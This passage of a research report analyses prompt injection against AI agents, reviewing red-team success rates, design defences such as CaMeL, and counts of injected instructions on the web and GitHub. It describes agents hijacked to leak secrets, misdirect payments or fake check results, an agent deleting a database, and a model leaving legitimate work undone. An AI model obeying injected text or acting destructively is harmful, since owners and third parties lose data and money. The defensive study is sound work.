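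The evidence for this view is strongest on harm to outsiders. The espionage campaign reached real organisations, as did some of the tests that went wrong in 2026, including one run by the UK AI Security Institute and one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A threat model that listed only the testers' own money, files and passwords would have left out the people whose systems the agents attacked.

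## Whether agents can be made to resist injected instructions

An agent that could reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's would have resisted both EchoLeak and AgentWorm. OpenAI and Anthropic have given very different impressions of whether such an agent can be built. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In July 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 in a web browser with its strongest safeguards, and no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder compared the two statements and described Anthropic's position as near-immunity in its own software.

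Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was talking about every attack anyone might invent, while Anthropic was reporting on the attacks in one test. The disagreement is over how far a good result against known attacks carries over to attacks nobody has tried yet.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is either the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. Suppose testers make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios, and ten of the 100 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario is also 10% if all the successes came in one scenario, but 100% if each scenario had one success.

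A fraudster who sends the same email to 100,000 agents cares mostly about the success rate per attempt, because even a rate of 0.1% would let him take over about 100 of them. An attacker who wants one particular firm's money and can write to it every day cares more about the success rate per scenario, because he needs to succeed only once.

Both rates depend on the test setup. An agent that views web pages through screenshots encounters different hostile text from one that edits code. Testers may attack a model on its own or a finished product, which often includes software that inspects incoming text or blocks suspicious actions. They also decide how many attempts to allow.

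The attacker's skill may matter most. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks, some of them written for older models, whereas an adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and tuned their attacks to each one. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

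### What 464 attackers achieved

The broadest public evidence comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to fool 13 models. In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it.

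About 3% of the attempts succeeded, or 8,648 attempts, and no model resisted every attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with Opus 4.5's low rate, participants made about 12,000 attempts against it and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. They broke all 37 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper limit for attacks limited to a single exchange with the agent. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off any filters around their models. But some rules lowered the rates. Every exploratory message counted as an attempt, and an agent that made a harmful payment and then told its user would usually have counted as a successful defence, even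 though the user's money would still have gone.

Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant pace throughout the competition. This suggests that each model had many weak points, since a model with only a few should have become harder to break as participants used them up. However, participants could reuse an approach that had worked once, which weakens this evidence.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. A sample of attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a Chinese open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers conclude that the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions, and that training each one to resist will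 not be enough.

More intelligent models were not reliably better at resisting injected instructions. Models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge were slightly harder to fool, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Resistance depended more on which company had trained the model.

### Why 200 attempts did not break everything

All 13 models are at least a year old, so the percentages mainly show how older models performed. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for newer models, and an odd result for Claude Opus 4.6 helps explain how to read them.

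VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. Over 200 attempts, the measured chance of at least one success was 78.6%. This is lower than it would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. In that case, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ, which is about 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200.

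The formula fails because the chance of success varied between tasks. Attacks succeeded easily on some tasks and failed in all 200 attempts on others. Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios. If the Opus 4.6 test did too, the 78.6% figure means that attacks succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios, where their average success rate was about 23%, and never in the other three. Safeguards reduced the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeded to 57.1%, or eight out of 14. In a coding test, no attack on the same model succeeded.

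The pattern is even clearer for Opus 5. In its test of computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. In both cases, the average overstates the danger of most tasks and badly understates the danger of a few. An owner would need to know whether paying invoices resembles the tasks where attacks succeeded, which she can't learn from a published percentage.

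### From 31.5% to zero, and back up to 91%

Anthropic's results for other models vary just as much with the conditions. The table's rates are shares of attempts. All the models had extended thinking switched on, except possibly Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic did not specify the setting.

| Model | Test | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, earlier test, 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% | 1.4% |
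| Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 scenarios, ten attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% in May, 0.08% in July |
| Opus 5 | The same browser test | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5 | Coding, with a stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, with the same stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Opus 4.8 scored 31.5% on a harder test than Opus 4.5 faced, so the score does not show that it is a worse model. In the harder test, professional testers attacked the agent through web pages that Anthropic had kept out of its training. The older Sonnet 4.6 failed that test 50.7% of the time, according to VentureBeat. The two figures for Opus 4.8 with safeguards probably differ because Anthropic changed the safeguards it measured. The July figure is for "auto mode", which combines a check on incoming text with a second program that blocks dangerous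 actions.

The zero result was largely due to auto mode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the company's Mythos 5 model failed in 29.7% of attempts on the same browser test without safeguards, and in none with auto mode on. Near-immunity was therefore a property of the whole product, and an owner who connects the same model to different software can't assume the same protection.

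The zero also has a margin of error. If none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that is about 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the limit to 0.23%, but ten attempts at the same scenario are not really independent. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. In its later system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that testers had developed its browser attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and then reused them on newer ones. Attacks developed against Opus 5 itself might have succeeded.

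The coding results suggest how much more often a stronger attacker can succeed. In July, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. With the check on incoming text switched on, it still succeeded in all 40 but needed more attempts.

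Anthropic calls this a stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later faced. Real attackers usually don't know what software surrounds an agent, and their repeated attempts may be detected. But they can practise on OpenClaw, because anyone can download it and run a copy with its standard settings.

### When one safeguard weakens another

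Part of the jump in the coding figures occurs because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers some of the requests sent to Anthropic's newest models. The newest models come with filters that detect requests about hacking or biology, and Opus 4.8 answers when a filter is triggered. Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable to injected instructions, so a filter meant to prevent misuse can make an injection attack on the user more likely to succeed.

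In the Fable 5.1 tests, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and all of the stronger attacker's successes came from those answers. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because a hacking filter determined which requests reached it, and the attacks that set off the filter may have been the most dangerous ones. Some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself, so its failures can't all be attributed to another model.

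Gray Swan's other test, which replays attacks collected in its competitions, shows no such problem. Fable 5.1 and its substitute were about equally hard to fool there, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded only 1.0% of the time. Most of those successes came when the agent operated a computer through its screen.

That test has changed too. In July, when it had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts. In the Fable 5.1 card, Opus 5 scored 4.8%, after Gray Swan had enlarged the test to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks and the substitute model was in use. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, so the like-for-like comparison shows that the risk fell by almost four fifths. Comparing that score with Opus 5's original 2.0% would suggest that the risk had only halved.

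Newer models have since replaced these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have published

Other companies have published much less. VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures in the spring of 2026 and found that no two used the same measure.

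OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, for resistance to known attacks through connectors, the links between its models and outside services such as mail. The score was 0.963, where 1 would mean perfect resistance, down from 0.998 for the previous model. Read as failure rates, these are 3.7% and 0.2%, so known attacks had become about 18 times as likely to work. As of June, Google had published no rate for its Gemini 3 models, only a statement that they resisted injection better. Meta tested a set of protective programs, which cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public test for agents that use tools. Because the test was static and measured the protective programs, the result is weak evidence of how Meta's own models would do in a product.

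OpenAI's 3.7% and Anthropic's 31.5% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI replayed attacks it already knew about, while Anthropic hired people to find attacks that worked. A company that tests itself harder will publish worse numbers, which gives its competitors a reason to test less rigorously or not publish their results.

Gray Swan's collection of attacks makes it possible to compare models from different companies, although the results appear in Anthropic's system cards. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the comparison. The rates for two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%. In the later, larger edition of the collection, the lowest rate for a model from a company other than Anthropic was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7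 Flash.

Anthropic's lead is probably real, even though it chose to publish a comparison that it wins. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but it tested the competing models as the public gets them, possibly with protections included. Anthropic also led in the March competition, where participants didn't know which model they were attacking. The size of the lead is less certain, because Claude's results include requests that its other filters diverted, and an attack may work better against a model if it was developed against earlier versions of that model.

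### The rate a shop owner would get

None of these figures was measured on an agent like the shop owner's. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to the company's own browser and desktop products, which include extra safeguards. Developers who connect to the model directly, as OpenClaw does, don't get those safeguards. If her agent ran on Opus 4.8 and she added no protection, 31.5% would be the closer estimate, though her agent reads mail more often than it browses.

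Her agent also differs from the tested products in its memory, skills and permissions. The two tests used different models, so AgentWorm's 63% success rate against OpenClaw doesn't contradict Anthropic's result of zero. The 63% rate shows what can happen when an owner has a capable model with no safeguards around it.

The owner of a shop with one laptop could add her own filter for injected instructions, but she would have no way to measure how well it worked. A large firm can hire testers to attack its agents before it uses them, as VentureBeat recommends, but she can't. Even if she could, the results would be out of date once she installed another skill the next month.

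### Designs that do not rely on the model's judgement

Like David C, some researchers assume that a model will sometimes obey hostile text. They design the surrounding software to limit the harm. Dziemian and colleagues conclude by calling for such designs.

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the owner's request but no outside text, and writes a short program listing the steps. A reading model handles the outside text but has no tools, so it can only fill in values the program needs. Ordinary software then runs the program.

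Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to pay the packaging supplier's invoice if the amount matches the order. The planning model writes the steps before the agent opens the invoice: find it, extract the amount and the account number, look up the order, compare the two amounts, and pay if they match. The reading model then extracts the two values. If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward her customer list, the agent won't send it, even if the reading model tries to follow the instruction, because the program has no step for sending the list and the reading model can't add one.

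Unlike an attack success rate, this guarantee holds however clever the hostile text is. But it covers only the choice of steps. The program already includes a payment, so a forged invoice can misdirect the money just by supplying the wrong account number.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL guards against false values by recording where each value came from and who may see it. Before each action, the software checks those records against rules. The shop owner might have a rule that payments may go only to accounts she typed in herself. The account number from the invoice is labeled as coming from an email, so the software refuses to pay it or asks her first. A similar rule could prevent the agent from sending customer records to any address it found in a message.

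The protection depends on how well somebody writes the rules. If her rule sends every new account number to her for approval, a supplier's real change of bank and a thief's false one will look the same on her phone. She can ring the supplier to check, but the software can't make her. The agent must also keep the labels when it saves something for later. MITRE found that OpenClaw's memory doesn't separate web content from the owner's commands. A labelled account number saved there could therefore lose its label by the next morning.

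Injected instructions can cause harm even if the agent never takes a forbidden action. If a user asks for a summary of a supplier's new terms, hostile text can make the summary false without breaking any rule about payments or addresses, and the user may sign a bad contract as a result.

### What these designs cost

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. The seven-point gap may understate the drawbacks in practice, because the test tasks come with clear instructions and rules that someone else has already written.

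This design is less useful when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, the shop owner might ask the agent to do whatever her accountant asks for in an email. The planning model can't write the steps for that, because it isn't allowed to read the email. She would have to do much of the work herself by reading the email and giving the agent a more specific instruction.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem constantly, since they normally look at each screen before choosing where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution, in which a planning model writes out the possible branches before it sees any screen. Injected instructions can't add new branches, but the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also alter the screen to steer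 the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, so the system needed further protections.

### Limiting what an agent may combine

A simpler approach, which needs no special planning model, is to limit an agent's powers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have at most two of three powers in any session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. This resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the third power includes actions such as making payments, so the rule also covers the forged invoice.

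She could follow the rule by splitting the job between two agents. One would read the mail and prepare a list of payments, with no access to the bank. Once she had approved the list, the other would use its access to the bank to make the payments, without seeing the mail. A hostile email could still lead to a false entry on the list, but no money would move until she had approved the list.

The rule doesn't make the remaining pairs of powers harmless. An agent that can read strangers' text and send messages, but has no private data, can still send fraudulent messages. Dividing the work between agents helps only if they pass each other simple values. If the first agent passes on whole emails, the second is reading untrusted text again. The owner can easily review three payments a week, but at 50 a day her approval becomes a formality.

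These designs can work alongside better-trained models. CaMeL, for instance, can't stop false summaries, but a model that is harder to fool would produce fewer of them. A firm could use the strict design only for payments and customer data, and let a well-trained model handle newsletters with fewer restrictions.

### What evidence would settle it

No test of a model could disprove OpenAI's claim. Showing that an attack works less than once in a million attempts would take about three million attempts without a success, by the same calculation that gives the margin of error for Anthropic's result of zero. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attackers who took part.

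A more useful measure is how much work a successful attack takes. If skilled people with a copy of the finished product needed a day to break one version, a month to break the next and a year to break the one after, injection would be becoming manageable for firms, even if it remained unsolved. The record so far is mixed. Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 against the same browser attacks, but a better-trained attacker raised its failure rate in coding from under 1% to over 90% within months.

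The fairest test would let outsiders attack the newest models in the products people use, with all safeguards on, and would reward successful attacks. Anthropic ran a week-long contest of this kind for Opus 4.8 and was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the July results. An independent body could run the same contest for every company and publish the results for each task, so that owners could see whether attacks succeeded on tasks like theirs.

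Researchers can prove that, under CaMeL and similar designs, an invoice cannot add a step to an agent's plan, but they don't yet know how much of a shop's work fits into plans written in advance. A trial in ordinary businesses could count how many tasks the agent hands back and how often it asks for approval. The trial should also include a few false account numbers to find out how many owners approve them.

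## How much attack and loss is actually occurring

How much a safeguard helps depends on how often an agent's owner is attacked, and nobody yet knows how often that happens to ordinary owners. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) concludes that indirect prompt injection has moved "from proof-of-concept to routine use" in the past year. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, however, finds that most reporting is still based on researchers' experiments and speculation, and little of it on attacks by criminals. Both companies sell security products, so only Proofpoint's finding goes against its commercial interest.

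Check Point supports its conclusion with a count of about 15,300 injected instructions on the web, but the researchers who counted them wrote that injection in web pages is "not yet a dominant threat".

### Instructions planted in web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false positives, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem when it scanned Common Crawl, where many early matches were research papers and blog posts on the subject.

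After these checks, 12,075 instructions remained, on 285 of nearly 25 million hosts. Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. They sorted the instructions by purpose. One instruction can have several purposes, so the counts for each purpose add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical aim |
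|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system | 8,894 | Make a program that copies web pages produce nonsense |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | Get an AI system to reveal itself in a form or forum |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replace the system's task, for no evident reason |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Obtain a good review, a citation or a recommendation |
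| Stealing data | 13 | Obtain secrets or the system's own instructions |

Most of the instructions found in the crawl seem to be aimed at programs that copy websites. Site operators wrote about 81% of them, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. The shop owner's agent could still be affected. If it visits a supplier's site to compare packaging prices, it may run into a trap meant for a scraper and return a useless table.

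Instructions sent to agents for defensive purposes can also cause harm. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the company had sent agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. An owner whose agent complied would have given away private data.

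The web count also measures injections that have built up over time, not how many attacks began in a given month. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the affected pages and found that 66% of those saved a year earlier already contained an injection. Much of the injected text is also copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the cases.

The researchers tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, presenting the pages in four formats and asking for a summary of each. Across all models, the instruction was followed in 3.9% of runs when the page was plain text and 1.1% when it kept its formatting code. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text runs. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was invisible to human readers, so a model has less basis for treating it differently from the rest of the page. In six runs, a model pointed out the injected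 instruction but still followed it.

These tests show whether a planted instruction can change a summary. The models had no tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would go on to send a file or make a payment.

### What a rate per million means for one shop

Dividing all 15,387 instructions by 1.2 billion pages gives about 13 per million, or one in roughly every 77,000 pages. At that rate, an agent that reads 100 pages a day would encounter one about every two years. The true average is probably lower, because the Censys and Shodan cases came from targeted searches. The crawl alone gives 10 per million, or one encounter in about 2.7 years.

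If the agent followed 8% of the instructions it met, the highest rate in the tests, it would obey one about every 26 years, and that one would probably be nonsense. But a million such agents would together meet 1,300 instructions a day and obey about 100 of them. A risk that one owner can reasonably ignore may still matter to a company whose model runs in all those agents.

The calculation assumes that the agent picks its pages at random. An agent that keeps returning to the same six suppliers' sites may never encounter an injected instruction, while one that searches job listings will probably encounter more than average. Hidden instructions are also much more common where writers have something to gain. A separate study found them in about 1% of CVs, or 10,000 per million.

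The average web rate is even less useful for judging an attack aimed at one person. Suppose a thief emails a forged invoice to each of 1,000 shops. All 1,000 have faced an attack, but the web rate stays the same because it excludes email. Even if he had put each invoice on its own web page and the researchers had found every one, the rate would have risen by less than one per million. A shop owner's risk depends on whether somebody wants her money and thinks her agent will send it.

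### What 142.7 million items on GitHub contained

GitHub is a better place to look for targeted attacks, because anyone with an account can write text that a particular project's agents will read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), who work for the security company Radware, examined 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. For earlier months and for comments, they used an archive that holds only part of GitHub's activity.

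The researchers searched for hidden comments, which GitHub leaves out of the page that people see but includes in the raw text that most agents receive. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it notes to human editors or ordinary software. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 that might contain instructions for AI. In 7,890, all the hidden text came from a form that GitHub had copied from the project. The researchers examined the other 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text meant for AI, or 16 per million items searched.

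Only 43 of these were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. In 19 of them, the attacker wanted passwords, access keys or other secrets that the agent could reach. In another 16, the attacker tried to use the agent for a side job, and in the other eight, the attacker tried to make it give a false verdict, for example that a report had passed its checks.

The attacks were rare but targeted. In 24 cases, the text addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nineteen of the attacks were aimed at projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied how the project worked. The agent that sorts issues for Google's Gemini command-line program faced four attacks between March and August. At the average rate, a project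 would receive about 13 million items for every four attacks.

It is hard to tell how many of the attackers were criminals. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because the same services can receive real secrets, but they excluded tests that were clearly labelled and harmless. Eleven of the attacks came from one account on a single day and asked visiting agents to promote that account's projects.

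The attack text also tends to stay online. As of 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online unchanged, some of them in issues that the projects had closed. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the item containing the attack.

### Whether the GitHub attacks would work

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, using simulated tools to prevent real damage. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast OpenAI model, carried out all or part of the instructions in eight cases (19%). Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort issues. Firms may well choose a small model for that job because the agent runs every time someone files a report.

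The other four models, including three from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family, never complied. With no successes in 43 attacks, the true compliance rate for such a model could still be as high as about 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which blocked the attack but also left the legitimate work undone.

When the researchers removed hidden comments from the items, every attack failed, even against the small model. That was almost inevitable, since they had searched only for attacks in hidden comments. Removing such comments would have stopped these 43 attacks, but an attacker who expects this can put the instruction in the visible text. The study's count excludes visible attacks, so it is a minimum.

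The models also gave only one response to each attack, whereas a real agent would take further steps and might face revised attempts.

### Growth that came from the projects themselves

The rate of hidden text for AI more than doubled over the four months with complete data. The table shows how much of the rise came from projects writing to their own agents.

| Month in 2026 | New issues and pull requests | All hidden text for AI, per million | Projects' messages to their own agents | Attacks |
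|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 7.0 | 35 | 15 |
| July | 22.0 million | 9.2 | 84 | 5 |
| August | 24.8 million | 14.7 | 86 | 8 |
| September | 29.4 million | 15.4 | 297 | 4 |

The overall rate rose by 8.4 per million, and about 8.2 of that came from projects' messages to their own agents. Attacks show no upward trend. Without the account that posted 11 of them in one day, the monthly figures are four, five, eight and four. Someone who saw only the total could easily report, wrongly, that prompt injection on GitHub had doubled in four months.

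These internal messages account for 1,519 cases in 178 projects, two thirds of everything the study found. They are markers that help several agents share a job. To take a task in one system, an agent posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. If its claim came first, it starts work, and the others leave the task alone. Other markers pass work between agents or record what an agent has already done.

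The markers are ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type one. A false claim could keep a project's agents away from an urgent repair, and a false approval could help a harmful change get through. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers across ten projects that recorded an approval, a bypassed check or a change that was ready to merge.

A forged marker would work only if the program that reads it fails to check who wrote it, and the researchers did not test whether programs check. They found no attack that copied a project's real marker. In the closest case, an outsider wrote a note that looked like an internal message to an issue-sorting agent, but used an invented format. The researchers recommend filtering hidden text by author, because removing all of it would also disable the projects' own systems. The shop owner would have a similar weakness if she ran two agents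 that left each other notes in a mailbox that strangers could write to.

### What the fivefold rise in detections measures

Check Point's figures come from the prompts its products inspect. Between March and May 2026, detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold and approached 1% of everything observed, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly the same. Check Point considers this consistent with indirect injection becoming a routine attack method.

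A rate of 1% is 10,000 per million, about 1,000 times the rate on the web. The two figures probably measure different things. Khodayari and colleagues counted instructions on public pages, while Check Point's products inspect what reaches an AI system, which can include attacks people type in themselves.

The rise may also have more than one cause. As firms adopted agents, prompts grew to include whole web pages, documents and the output of other tools. Longer prompts give attackers more places to hide an instruction and filters more harmless text to misread. In the GitHub study, the stronger of the two screening models labelled 1,019 of the hand-checked items as attacks, and the researchers agreed with only 32 of those labels. Check Point's filter may be far more accurate, but an unchecked count can include many false positives.

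The steady rate for short prompts is some evidence that the rise was real, because if Check Point had just made its filter more sensitive, detections of short prompts would probably have risen too. But a detection shows only that a filter flagged some text, not that an agent would have obeyed it or that anyone lost anything.

Google's scan suggests slower growth. It found that malicious injections on the web rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues. At that pace, the number would grow by about a fifth in two months, not fivefold, though the two figures cover different periods and sources of text. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google saw few advanced attacks, even though researchers had published working examples in 2025. Google took this as a sign that attackers were not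 yet using that research at scale.

### What criminals are buying

Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools on underground forums that inject instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Some calendars add an invitation before the owner has accepted it, so an agent that summarises the day's meetings might read the instructions without the owner doing anything.

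Advertisements for the tools show that sellers expect customers, but they don't show that the tools work. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and says it has not seen hidden instructions of this kind in regular or large-scale use. It suggests that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Check Point reports that criminals had earlier bought chatbots built for crime, found many of them technically weak, and mostly gone back to ordinary commercial models.

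Some criminals have nevertheless tried injection. Proofpoint cites a scam page that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found to contain hidden text meant to get AI systems that review ads to approve it. In a May bulletin, Check Point Research (2026) also mentioned phishing campaigns that used indirect prompt injection.

The same bulletin describes one person who used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies. This is serious evidence of AI use in crime, but the AI was the intruder's own tool. Counting such cases together with attacks on other people's agents would make both trends harder to see.

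### Why published attacks are a poor guide

News coverage can make attacks seem more common than they are, because outlets report successful demonstrations but not uneventful days. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days. This is good evidence that agents are vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often they are attacked outside research.

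The same problem affects academic surveys. In November, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) published *Agents of Chaos*, a literature review that shares its main title with the two-week OpenClaw experiment but is separate from it. They collected 284 kinds of attack from 98 sources. The largest group was attacks through tools and MCP, with 70, followed by prompt injection, with 57. They warn that these frequencies reflect the literature, "not real-world prevalence or severity". Researchers can publish a paper about a new attack but usually not about another use of an old one, even though the old one may do more damage.

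Even the number of kinds of attack depends on who is counting. Two people independently coded the same sources and recorded 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 matched. They had to agree on which records described the same attack before they could settle on a total.

Repetition can also mislead companies that test their own agents. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of test attacks may contain the same attack many times. Zorz also reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack.

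### Losses that somebody has confirmed

Confirmed losses follow a different pattern from attempted attacks. Researchers found EchoLeak and ShadowLeak before any known victim did, and neither the web study nor the GitHub study traced an injected instruction to a loss. Better-documented losses include passwords stolen through malicious skills and the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted with no attacker involved. Most of the harmful incidents collected by Wang, Alam and colleagues also involved no attacker.

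On this evidence, an owner in 2026 had more reason to expect a loss from her agent's own mistake than from an injected instruction. But owners notice mistakes much more easily than stolen data, so the evidence is a stronger reason to guard against mistakes than to ignore injection.

The confirmed cases also come from a period when agents were new and people were easier to deceive than agents. If criminals found that agents approve forged invoices more often than bookkeepers do, losses could rise quickly even without better attacks.

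### Harms that no one is counting

The best measurements cover public web pages and GitHub projects. They leave out most of what the shop owner's agent reads, including her email, calendar and private messages. Common Crawl has few pages that require a login, and it can miss a site that shows hostile text only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues searched for written phrases, so they could not find instructions inside images and may have missed many in languages other than English.

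Some victims never learn that they have anything to report. If a hidden instruction in a CV makes a hiring agent favour that applicant, the candidate who should have got the job receives an ordinary rejection. If an injected instruction changes a summary, the agent's owner may make a bad purchase and blame her own judgement.

Other losses are misclassified or never recorded. Suppose the shop owner's agent pays £400 on a forged invoice. Her bank would probably record invoice fraud, just as it would if she had made the payment herself. If she decided £400 wasn't worth a complaint, nobody would record the loss. If her agent passed an instruction to a supplier's agent, the supplier might not know where it came from.

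A common system of incident reports could fill some of the gaps in what is known about attacks and losses. A useful report would state whether an agent took the harmful action, what it had read beforehand, what access it used, who bore the loss and how somebody noticed. With those details, investigators could distinguish a forged invoice that fooled only the agent from one that would have fooled the owner too. They could also recognise the same attack across several businesses, which no single owner can do. Reports of failed attacks would also show which precautions had worked.

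Calculating a rate of attack or loss from reports would also require a reliable count of agents and their tasks, and the reports would omit losses that owners had missed.

Investigators could look for those losses by searching the records of a random sample of agents, whether or not the owners suspected a problem. Anthropic did something similar when it searched its own transcripts after the July incidents. Nobody can do the same for OpenClaw, because its records sit on the disks of separate owners. Owners could volunteer their records, but these contain their mail and their customers' details, and the owners most willing to share them may also be the most careful.

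## Who can carry the burden of defence

An agent's owner can decide whether it may pay invoices, but she can't repair OpenClaw's code, inspect every skill on ClawHub or set rules for the companies that make models. She, her employer, the companies and volunteers who supply the software, and the state could each do part of the work of defence. If she runs a small shop, she has an employer's responsibilities without a security department.

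### The advice users give one another

Akhond and colleagues found 543 practical suggestions in 315 comments on the Reddit posts they had studied, and sorted the suggestions into seven strategies.

| Strategy | Share of suggestions | What it could mean in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | 27% | A login for the agent that can't reach the savings account |
| Isolate the agent | 17% | A separate machine or a sandbox |
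| Keep watch | 14% | A record of what the agent opened, sent and paid |
| Vet add-ons | 12% | A bookkeeping skill she wrote herself |
| Protect credentials | 10% | Saved passwords in a place the agent can't read |
| Require approval | 10% | A request for her consent before each payment |
| Close the network | 10% | A control panel that outsiders can't reach |

The shares measure how often people recommended each strategy. Nobody tested whether following it reduced losses. The commenters probably know more about computers than the shop owner. One advised giving an agent a GitHub access token that only lets it propose code changes, which is sound advice for someone who already knows how to restrict a token.

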